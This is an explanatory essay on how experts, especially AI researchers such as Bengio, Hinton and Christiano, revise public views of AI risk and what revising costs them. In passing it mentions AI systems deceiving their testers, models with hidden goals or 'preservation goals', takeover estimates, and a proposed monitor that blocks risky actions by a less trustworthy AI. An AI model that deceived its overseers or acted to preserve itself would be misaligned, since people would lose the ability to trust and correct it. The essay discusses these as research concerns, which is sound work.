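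Experts whose predictions failed often had explanations. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarizes Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* and lists three of the defenses he catalogued: being off on timing, the close call and bad luck. An expert who had wrongly predicted a government's fall might say that it will still fall, that a coup nearly brought it down, or that it survived through an unforeseeable fluke. Tetlock also studied how experts respond to the suggestion that history could easily have gone another way. Many conceded the point but argued that other forces would soon have brought events back to the same course, which left their theory intact.

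Any of these defenses can be true. Events given an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five, so an expert with a good theory will sometimes be wrong through bad luck. The defenses are more suspicious when someone uses them only after a failed prediction. An expert whose prediction came true could also say that it nearly didn't, but the subtitle of Tetlock's 1998 paper on the subject describes a one-sided habit: "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". In that paper, experts who relied heavily on such defenses after a failed prediction kept most of their confidence, while those who used them little became less sure. The defenses may have protected the belief, or experts who had good reasons to keep the belief may have been readier to defend it.

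Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes worked harder to take in conflicting ideas, and the best forecasters were moderate foxes. But journalists tended to seek out hedgehogs, who were more decisive. Famous experts might therefore seem unusually stubborn because reporters chose stubborn people to quote, even if fame had no effect on them. The same may be true of the AI researchers whose estimates appear in the news.

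### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, scientists' commitments can hold back a whole field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research.

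Azoulay and colleagues used a search algorithm to find papers on the same topic as each paper on which a scientist was the last-named author in the five years before death. In the life sciences, the last-named author is the head of the laboratory. They counted each set of papers as a subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve subfields. In all, the dead scientists had 3,076, which Azoulay and colleagues compared with 31,142 similar subfields belonging to star scientists who were still alive.

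After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield and other researchers published more. In the 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers came mostly from researchers new to the subfield, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

The study measured publications and funding, not beliefs, so it can't confirm Planck's claim, though its results are consistent with it. Outsiders may have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous expert, even one who was open to new ideas. Azoulay and colleagues favor this explanation over deliberate obstruction by the stars, fewer than 1% of whom sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. They found stronger signs of gatekeeping by the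 stars' surviving collaborators. Fewer outsiders entered a field when those collaborators were a close-knit group or held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals. Earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than newcomers.

A field can therefore be slow to change even if its leaders would change their minds when challenged, because few people challenge them. The study includes a warning against applying its results to sciences organized differently from biomedicine. AI safety is also much younger, and many of its founders are still working.

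### The flood that never came

The best-known evidence that commitment can make people resist facts comes from a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group covertly. They reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that after the saucers failed to come, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. The researchers had predicted this, and the case helped make cognitive dissonance famous.

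Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly opened papers and concluded that its main claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's most important follower, had written to editors, and a magazine had printed the prophecy. The book also classified similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a cemetery salesman, and the book treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. It used a similar talk with an airman on December 18, after a first promised rescue had failed, to illustrate the group's technique for winning converts.

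The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Members regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failed rescue, he mocked Martin's first attempted explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the now-famous message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

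The group soon broke up, and Kelly found no sign that Martin or the Laugheads promoted the prophecy afterward. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly treats this as recanting, but it reads at least as much like a denial that she had ever made the prediction. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which is the kind of reinterpretation Festinger would have expected. Kelly also acknowledges that members kept believing for some days, that there is no record of the Laugheads formally recanting, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space.

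In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Ryan Whalen accepts that Kelly exposed many ethical breaches but notes that not everyone thinks the older work has collapsed. The laboratory evidence for dissonance doesn't depend on that work. But the claim that fervor grows after a failed prophecy now has little support, because researchers who later followed other groups, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found less conviction or less recruiting afterward. Even Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, stopped promoting it once the date had passed, though he kept the broader beliefs that had made it plausible, which the passing of a date couldn't disprove.

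### Forecasts without a quarterly score

The analysts underreacted even though they learned the right answer every three months. AI researchers get no such answer about extinction, so they may be more stubborn still, but they also have less evidence to react to. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years at 10% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, each spreading it evenly over the decade. A first year without a catastrophe is 99% likely on the pessimist's view and 99.99% likely on the skeptic's, so it hardly favors either. After that year, the pessimist should lower the estimate for the remaining nine years only to about 9%, and an observer could easily mistake such a small change for a refusal to learn.

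Beshears and Milkman could identify stubborn analysts by comparing their reactions with those of colleagues who had made ordinary forecasts and seen the same news, and by checking their forecasts against what the company finally earned. Nobody has a final outcome to check views of catastrophic risk against, and researchers dispute what a normal reaction to news would be. When an AI system deceives its testers, a pessimist may take it as a sign of worse to come, and a skeptic as a fault that engineers found in time. The two would have to agree on how much the news should have changed their views, and in which direction, before anyone could measure how far either had underreacted.

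## What does a scientist lose by admitting a mistake?

The signaling models predict that observers will think less of an expert who changes position. Psychologists have tested a version of this by describing a scientist whose published finding looks doubtful and asking people to rate them. They have also asked scientists how much damage they would expect in that situation. Other researchers have tracked scientists' citations and careers after a journal retracted, or formally withdrew, one of their papers.

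### How people rate a scientist who admits an error

For *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 US adults. Respondents read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, then rated X's ability, X's ethics and how likely the result was to be true. They rated all three again after each of eight possible sequels. In one sequel, X repeated the study, failed to get the same result and published the failure. Respondents then thought the original result was less likely to be true, but their ratings of X rose, by *d* = 0.26 for ability and *d* = 0.44 for ethics. In another, X dismissed the failed repeat, and the ratings fell by *d* = 0.34 for ability and *d* = 0.29 for ethics.

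The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Respondents' first ratings of X had a standard deviation of about two points on a scale from −6 to +6, so X's ratings rose by roughly half a point for ability and a little under one point for ethics.

Ebersole and colleagues got similar answers from 428 students and 313 psychology researchers. But the researchers' answers to another question suggest that respect doesn't always help a career. They compared a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. By wide margins, they judged the one with certain results to be the better scientist, but thought the one with exciting results was more likely to get and keep a job.

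Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues (2024), in *Facets of Trust in Science*, repeated the survey with 564 adults in Austria. The table shows how far ratings moved from the first rating, in units of *d*.

| Sequel | Ability, US | Ethics, US | Ability, Austria | Ethics, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirms X's result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.37 | +0.29 |
| X publishes their own failed repeat | +0.26 | +0.44 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
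| X dismisses their own failed repeat | −0.34 | −0.29 | −0.73 | −0.72 |
| X moves on without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.58 |

Brohmer and colleagues treated any effect between −0.20 and +0.20 as practically zero, and by that standard publishing the failure neither helped nor hurt X in Austria. Participants rated X's ability 1.6 points lower on an 11-point scale when X dismissed the failure than when X published it.

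However, respondents knew about the failed repeat in both cases. When a real scientist doesn't publish a failed repeat, colleagues see only the original paper and can't penalize the scientist for hiding anything. A fairer comparison is between X's rating after publishing the failure and the first rating, when respondents knew only that X had published a result. By that measure, publishing the failure raised X's rating modestly in the US and left it roughly unchanged in Austria.

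Scientists have more to gain from an admission when someone else has already exposed the problem. After another researcher failed to reproduce a scientist's result, Austrians lowered their rating of the scientist's ability by 0.51. If the scientist attacked the other researcher's methods, the rating was 0.70 below its original level. The rating was back to about its original level if the scientist agreed that the result might be wrong, and 0.33 above it if the scientist began a new study to find out why the results differed.

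Other experiments with the public had similar results. *No harm in being self-corrective*, by Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, found in two studies with 702 people that researchers who criticized their own work seemed more trustworthy and credible than those who didn't. In the second study, the difference came largely from low ratings of researchers who didn't criticize their own work. Five later experiments, with 2,420 Americans in all, used mock news stories about a professor whose finding another team couldn't reproduce. Readers trusted the professor more for admitting the error than for refusing to admit it.

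In those experiments, an admission didn't directly increase trust in science as a whole. In one, readers who saw the professor admit the mistake were slightly less willing to fund science in general than readers who learned that nobody had asked the professor to respond. That difference may not hold up, but it suggests that a scientist who admits a mistake could gain trust while science loses some support.

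### What scientists expect to happen

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had blogged that it was probably a statistical fluke. About half imagined the finding was their own, and the rest imagined it was someone else's. The scientist in the story then either admitted on social media to being wrong or said the effect was still real. Respondents rated the damage to that scientist's reputation on 15 items, each scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

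| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits error | Scientist stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own (damage expected from other scientists) | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's (respondent's own opinion of that scientist) | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Averaged over both responses, scientists expected damage of 2.87 to themselves but reported only 2.24 when judging someone else. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication will hurt them. The evidence that scientists misjudge the effect of admitting an error is weaker. Overall, they expected an admission to make almost no difference, but it improved their opinion of a colleague. However, the expected and reported effects differed significantly only on the items about suspicion of the scientist's other work. On those items, respondents tended to expect an admission to increase suspicion, while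 those judging a colleague were somewhat less suspicious after one.

The two groups also answered different questions. People who imagined their own finding failing rated statements beginning "Other scientists would", while the others rated statements beginning "I would". If scientists think they are more forgiving than they are, the 2.24 is too low and their fears may be accurate. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that respondents may have described how people ought to react. The study also had no comparison group in which the finding held up, so it can't show how much a failed replication damages a scientist's reputation.

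*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* reads this research the opposite way. It suggests that scientists' fears may be well founded, because respondents in the survey by Ebersole and colleagues thought less of a researcher whose result another scientist failed to reproduce. Both readings can be right, since admitting the error can repair some of the damage that a failed replication can do to a researcher's reputation.

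### Citations and careers after a retraction

Retraction records show what scientists did rather than what they said they would do. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined whether a retraction reduces citations to the author's earlier, unretracted papers. It compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had been cited about as often before the retraction. Five or more years after the retraction, the earlier papers were receiving 12.5% fewer citations a year than the matched papers if someone other than the authors had reported the problem. If the authors had reported it themselves, there was no significant loss.

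Only 21.9% of the retractions were self-reported, and Lu and colleagues note that those errors may have been more innocent or easier to explain. So the result doesn't show that someone who had faked data could have kept their citations by confessing. Mongeon and Larivière's *Costly Collaborations* (2014) suggests that the reason for a retraction matters a great deal. Citations fell for scientists who had coauthored papers retracted for fraud, but rose slightly for those whose papers were retracted for honest errors.

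Some scientists who have admitted mistakes say it did them little harm. According to The Publication Plan (2017), the researcher Daniele Fanelli interviewed 14 authors who had retracted papers because of honest mistakes, and they reported no negative consequences. The statistician Andrew Gelman has corrected four of his published papers, two of which had errors serious enough to justify retraction. Gelman (2018) wrote that his career was still going fine, and that any harm from the corrections would be fair. But a correction is less risky for an established professor than for someone looking for a first job.

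Citations to old papers can also hold steady after their author has left science. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) compared 2,743 researchers who had papers retracted with similar researchers who had not, and found that those with retractions stopped publishing earlier. Those who left around the time of the retraction tended to be less experienced, and were more likely to have had a paper retracted for misconduct or plagiarism than for a mistake.

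The difference in how many authors left was larger for retractions that attracted more attention online. About three-quarters of retracted papers got no online attention in the months around the retraction. Publicity may cause authors to leave, but the most publicized cases may also involve the worst misconduct, and Memon and colleagues can't fully separate the two effects.

### Why most scientists keep their doubts to themselves

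Scientists don't seem to admit errors often, even if they lose little by doing so. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly how their own mistakes had led them to lose confidence in one of their findings. The project began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to report. It received only 13 statements. In one, Simine Vazire admitted picking out the most striking results for a paper with 740 citations.

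The project also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those cases were on the public record. About 12% of all respondents, nearly 40 people, had a case that met the project's strict criteria. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the respondents came mainly from mailing lists and social media and don't represent scientists in general.

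Those who had stayed silent could give several reasons:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Worry about hurting coauthors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would perceive it | 24% |

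Fear about reputation came last on this list, though some people may not have wanted to admit it even anonymously. "Not sure enough" could also reflect a good deal of reluctance, since a scientist who dreads admitting a mistake has a reason to keep looking for certainty. But most of the reasons would remain even if every scientist knew their colleagues would forgive them. Rohrer and colleagues add that correcting old work takes time away from new research, and that others are less likely to count it as a real contribution.

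Scientists may exaggerate the reputational cost of admitting a mistake. Still, the stigma is strong enough that the Center for Scientific Integrity created an annual prize for scientists who correct substantial errors in their own work (*Announcing ‘The Ctrl-Z Award’ to honor researchers who correct the scientific record*). The prize is worth $2,500 (Retraction Watch, 2026).

### When the audience has already taken sides

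An AI researcher thinking of revising a public view of AI risk is in a different position from Researcher X. Respondents knew nothing about X except one finding, and had no reason to want it to be true or false. Ebersole and colleagues say they didn't test the effects of opposing "camps" or the researcher's prior reputation. Brohmer and colleagues likewise don't know whether their results would hold for contested subjects such as climate change or vaccination.

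A researcher who admits a mistake may lose respect on one side of a debate and gain it on the other. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, in which onlookers thought less of people who gave in during a brief argument, but the person who had persuaded them thought more of them. A pessimist who lowers their p(doom) might win respect from skeptics and lose it among fellow pessimists, and the reverse might happen to a skeptic who becomes worried. A survey that averaged the two reactions could show no loss of respect, even if the researcher's employer, donors and closest colleagues were all among those who thought less of them.

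The two sides may also disagree about whether there was an error to admit. In the vignettes, respondents learned that the study had failed to replicate, which made an admission look honest. Disputes about extinction have no such test, so an ally who still finds the original argument convincing may think the researcher showed poor judgment or gave in to pressure, and give no credit for honesty.

A single paper is usually a small part of a scientist's work. Researchers in Lu and colleagues' sample had each published about 26 earlier papers, most of which could stand without the retracted one. But if a researcher has written a book about AI risk, founded an organization to reduce it and advised governments on it, much of that work may depend on their original estimate of the risk. They would also find it harder to avoid publicity. Memon and colleagues' findings on attention are a reason to expect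 famous researchers to lose more, though revising a forecast is very different from misconduct.

The public may also react differently to revisions when the stakes are high. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner reported in 2020 that scientists' revisions to COVID-19 projections seemed to have reduced trust in science. If people react the same way to revised AI forecasts, a researcher who isn't worried about their own credibility might still hesitate to revise a forecast for fear of damaging the field's.

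Some of the reasons scientists gave for staying silent in the Loss-of-Confidence survey should matter less for AI risk. A scientist who isn't sure that a finding is wrong may see no point in announcing a vague doubt, but a researcher can express that doubt by slightly lowering a published p(doom). Well-known researchers also can't say that nobody noticed their original claim. But the concern for coauthors could be much stronger in an organization whose staff took their jobs because they shared the founder's view.

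A better test would have committed pessimists and committed skeptics rate a researcher who had just revised a p(doom). Half of each group would read about an increase and half about a decrease. Participants would also need to say whether they would still hire, fund or work with that researcher, because the psychologists who admired the careful scientist expected the exciting one to get the job.

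## Which AI researchers have changed their public view of AI risk, and what followed?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from well-known researchers who have publicly revised their views of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has done so twice. He became alarmed in 2023 and much more hopeful by January 2026, and he has explained both changes at length.

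### How Bengio became alarmed

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that until the previous winter he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from weaker systems long before then. He had also assumed that human-level systems would work quite differently from current ones, which made it hard to design safety measures for them. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but continued his own research into giving neural networks deliberate reasoning.

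Bengio had already read an early version of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about losing control of superhuman AI. He writes that he understood Russell's case intellectually but hadn't absorbed what it meant for his own career. In April 2026 Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that Bengio had called such fears "ridiculous" in The New York Times in 2019. Bengio thought he had meant the scenario in the *Terminator* films, but admitted that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that any danger was far off.

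Bengio's reasons for calm all depended on the timeline, so they would all fail if AI progressed much faster than he expected. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Several papers, including some of Bengio's, had argued that this kind of reasoning needed ingredients current systems lacked. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply them.

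In 2023, Yoshua Bengio cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. The new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so people will be able to check the forecast, which they could hardly have done with the old one.

The shorter timeline made the danger urgent, but Bengio became convinced that there was a danger by reading more of the safety literature in 2023. He concluded from it that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also accepted an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, his mentor, that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass people because computers can share what they learn much faster than humans, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second.

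Bengio told the BBC that this was hard when you have "built your career, your identity" around bringing something good to society. The BBC's headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying so. He told Time that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

Some of what followed Yoshua Bengio's change of view helped his standing. He testified before the US Senate and went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of an agreement among 30 countries. He wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how people could misuse his research. He could have protected himself by saying only that the technology had changed, as politicians do when they change position.

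Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, saw the same products and wasn't alarmed. In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Faster progress is a reason to reconsider only for someone who was calm because they thought powerful AI was far off, so keeping his view doesn't make LeCun more biased than Bengio.

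### Bengio's own explanation

Bengio doesn't think evidence alone changed his mind. He told Wiblin that before 2023 he had looked away from the risk because he wanted to feel good about his work, and that money had nothing to do with it. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he credited "love, not fear" for the change. He said he began taking the arguments seriously when he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

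This fits the theory of cognitive dissonance well and plausibly explains why Bengio stopped avoiding the subject. Love for a grandchild can push someone to examine an argument they had been avoiding, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, and it can also make a frightening argument seem stronger than it is. Bengio acknowledges in the essay that biases probably still affect his thinking.

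Wiblin objected that each side can explain away the other's views like this. Skeptics say that safety researchers have read too much science fiction or need to believe that their work matters, and Wiblin finds that frustrating and unpersuasive. Bengio agreed that people have to answer one another's arguments one by one. He said that for a while he had hoped somebody would reassure him, and that he had talked to people who expected AI to turn out fine, but their arguments didn't convince him. That search is better evidence of open-mindedness than his account of his emotions, because he was looking for reasons to give up the new view shortly after adopting it.

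### Why Bengio became more hopeful

In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He was now "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals, because of research he was leading at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025.

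Bengio calls his proposal Scientist AI. Developers currently train a language model to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like. Since people sometimes lie, the model learns to produce false statements too. Bengio's example is a job candidate who tells an interviewer "I agree with you". In his scheme, the training data would record that the candidate *said* this, which is certainly true. The model would then estimate how likely it is that the candidate really agrees, and how likely other explanations are, such as wanting the job.

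If this works, the system will estimate what is true and have no goals of its own. Companies could use it to estimate how likely each action proposed by a less trustworthy AI is to cause harm, and block the risky ones. By April 2026 Bengio had also extended the design to systems that act, which would use the predictor to identify actions that would achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal.

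He told Wiblin that he was optimistic mainly because about eight months of mathematical work had given him conditions under which an AI would have a vanishingly small chance of doing something bad of its own accord. But he had not yet published the proofs for the predictor, so in early 2026 other researchers mostly had to take his word for it. Anyone had been able to try the product that changed his mind in 2023.

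Critics doubted that the approach would be as solid in practice, or ready before companies built dangerous systems by other means. Wiblin also questioned Bengio's suggestion that it might produce more capable AI, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different approach, and didn't really understand his. He conceded to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic AI risk share his optimism.

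If, by Bengio's own account, wanting to feel good about his work once made him underestimate the danger, the same wish could now make him overestimate his solution. This isn't a reason to think the mathematics is wrong, and other researchers can check it once he publishes.

The change was also narrower than the headlines suggested. In May 2026 Bengio was again warning that machines with "preservation goals" could bring humanity closer to extinction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). He can consistently believe that a solution exists and that companies may not use it. Someone with both beliefs could become far more confident about the science but only a little less worried about the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if companies build it with current methods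 and a 1% risk if they use a safe design. Someone who learns that a safe design exists, but gives companies only a 25% chance of adopting it in time, should lower their estimate from 20% to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 1% = 15.25%.

That calculation leaves out misuse, which Bengio now worries about more. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control, because he could now see a way to avoid losing control. He did not change his mind about the need for precaution. He considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable, so he would still call for precaution if the risk fell from 20% to 15%, or even to 2%.

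### Hinton and Hofstadter

Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He no longer believed this, partly because of the argument about computers sharing knowledge that Bengio later cited. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, the same as Bengio's. He had left Google so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He was 75, so giving up the job was probably easier for him than it would have been for a younger researcher. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for much earlier work on neural networks, so his warnings evidently hadn't ruined his standing among scientists.

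Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is weaker evidence for those conclusions than it sounds, because they had been close colleagues for decades and were reacting to the same few products. A surprising product that misled one of them about the pace of progress could easily have misled the other.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had more of his reputation tied to doubts about AI. In a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that Google Translate processed text without understanding it. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that computers could match human intelligence in principle but, like Bengio, had considered this too remote to worry about. The new language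 models made him fear that machines would soon eclipse humanity. He called the experience traumatic, and David Brooks soon devoted a New York Times column to his change of mind. Hofstadter's fear was that machines would surpass people, not that they would kill them, and he gave no probability of catastrophe.

### How much Paul Christiano changed

Christiano's case differs because he had worried about AI for years before he raised the alarm in 2026. Chivers describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His published estimates were less comforting. In the April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that the figures were precise to only about half a significant digit.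 Later that year he gave Patel, a podcast host, a timeline for AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure for capturing most of a star's energy.

In November 2026 he returned to the podcast with new estimates, which Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published.

| When | What Christiano was estimating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover, no end date | 22% |
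| Autumn 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030 | 15% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2040 | 40% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | about 1/3 |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

His timeline became much shorter. In 2023 he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving within about six years, and in 2026 he gave superintelligence about a 33% chance of arriving within a year.

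It is harder to tell whether he also came to think superintelligence more dangerous. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, his two 2026 figures imply a risk of roughly 0.10/0.33 = 30% once it arrives. This is a rough minimum because he estimated the one-third on the assumption that developers don't slow down, while his 10% includes the possibility that they do. His 22% from 2023 was for any takeover at any time, so the later figure is higher, though the difference may be within the imprecision Christiano warned about with his remark on half a digit.

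Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That is close to the 46% chance Christiano gave in 2023 of humanity ruining its future, although the conditions differ, so most of the change that outsiders can measure is in when he expects the danger to come. Someone who saw only the headlines might think he had gone from optimist to pessimist.

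Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also cited an assessment by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Both bear directly on how soon AI might automate its own development, but much less on whether a superintelligent system would turn against people. This again suggests that he changed his mind mainly about timing.

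He had joined OpenAI's board two months earlier, and he called for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view. His board seat gave the warning more publicity than a blog post would have received. It could also make the warning awkward to withdraw if 2027 passes without incident, even though that would be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate.

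### Too fast, too late or about right

Christiano's revision influenced some of his colleagues. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was already shortening his timelines. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he gave Christiano's words "considerable weight" and said that they pushed him further in that direction. It is reasonable to give weight to an expert's opinion, but it means that observers shouldn't count the two revisions as separate evidence. If ten researchers revise their timelines after reading the same METR assessment, and ten more do so after listening to the first ten, one mistake in the assessment could make all twenty wrong.

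Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought that the revisions were in the right direction but overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he wrote that many of them "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. His complaint about late updates recalls the forecasting tournament, in which the less accurate forecasters tended to make rare, large revisions. However, a researcher who adjusts an estimate every week but gives an interview only once every three years may seem to the public to have changed all at once.

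Others thought people were changing their views too quickly. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, then retreated from it in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), less than three weeks after METR published. He argues that METR measured only how far AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate this research, but think that other things, such as collecting data in other fields, will hold up progress beyond it. Even a perfect measurement of research speed gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli's reversal is small, but it shows that a writer can quickly retract an endorsement that is only a few weeks old.

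Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate, blames the culture of the leading laboratories in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He writes that employees there were already anxious and that a competitive environment amplifies any concern. He remembers loud safety debates in 2023 and 2024 about risks that did not appear when predicted. His criticism is a good reason not to treat a wave of revisions as proof that the new views are correct. But the employees can see unreleased systems that Lambert can't, so they may also be reacting to better evidence.

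### Doubters who moved in 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it possible in 2027, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). His reasons included debates with other people and rapid progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research is partly like these problems, because developers can run an experiment and measure whether a model improved.

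He had spent a year and a half arguing that current models were less useful than they seemed because they lacked basic learning abilities. He still makes that argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he says a system like GPT-6 can't automate all office work. But he now claims that AI can automate AI research first, which would then produce systems without these weaknesses. One commenter asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, and he answered this and other objections in a public discussion less than two weeks after the essay appeared. But he interviews researchers for a living and isn't one himself, so changing his view didn't call decades of his own scientific work into question.

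The historian Rutger Bregman used to believe critics who called AI a con, and when he met young researchers working on rogue AI, he thought "what a waste of talent". In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he says the people he dismissed had the better forecasting record. A good record of forecasting AI's capabilities is a reason to trust someone's next forecast about capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust their forecast of catastrophe, which no past event has tested.

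An argument can also change a person's mind without any new forecast. The blogger Fernando Borretti used to assume that even if AI took over all work, people could live comfortably on payments from the state. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), he writes that he became worried when he asked why a state would keep paying people who had no economic or political power. Workers can strike now, but they would lose that leverage if nobody needed their labor. Borretti sets out each old belief and his reasons for it before explaining what changed, so readers can judge whether he has answered his earlier reasons.

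Partial concessions are easier to overlook. The philosopher Dan Williams defends a form of skepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), but separates the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change, so a skeptic can grant the first and still dispute the other two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take until about 2040, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is high for someone on the doubtful side of a debate, but without a comparable earlier estimate, outsiders can't tell whether Erdil's view has changed.

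### Researchers who became less worried

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, led a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aimed to make AI safe partly through mathematical proof. By July 2026 his p(doom) had fallen to 5% and he had turned to a different agenda, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He still considered proof tools essential, but he no longer thought countries would coordinate on using AI safely. He hoped instead that well-aligned AI systems would recognize shared ideas of what is good and cooperate against dangerous systems.

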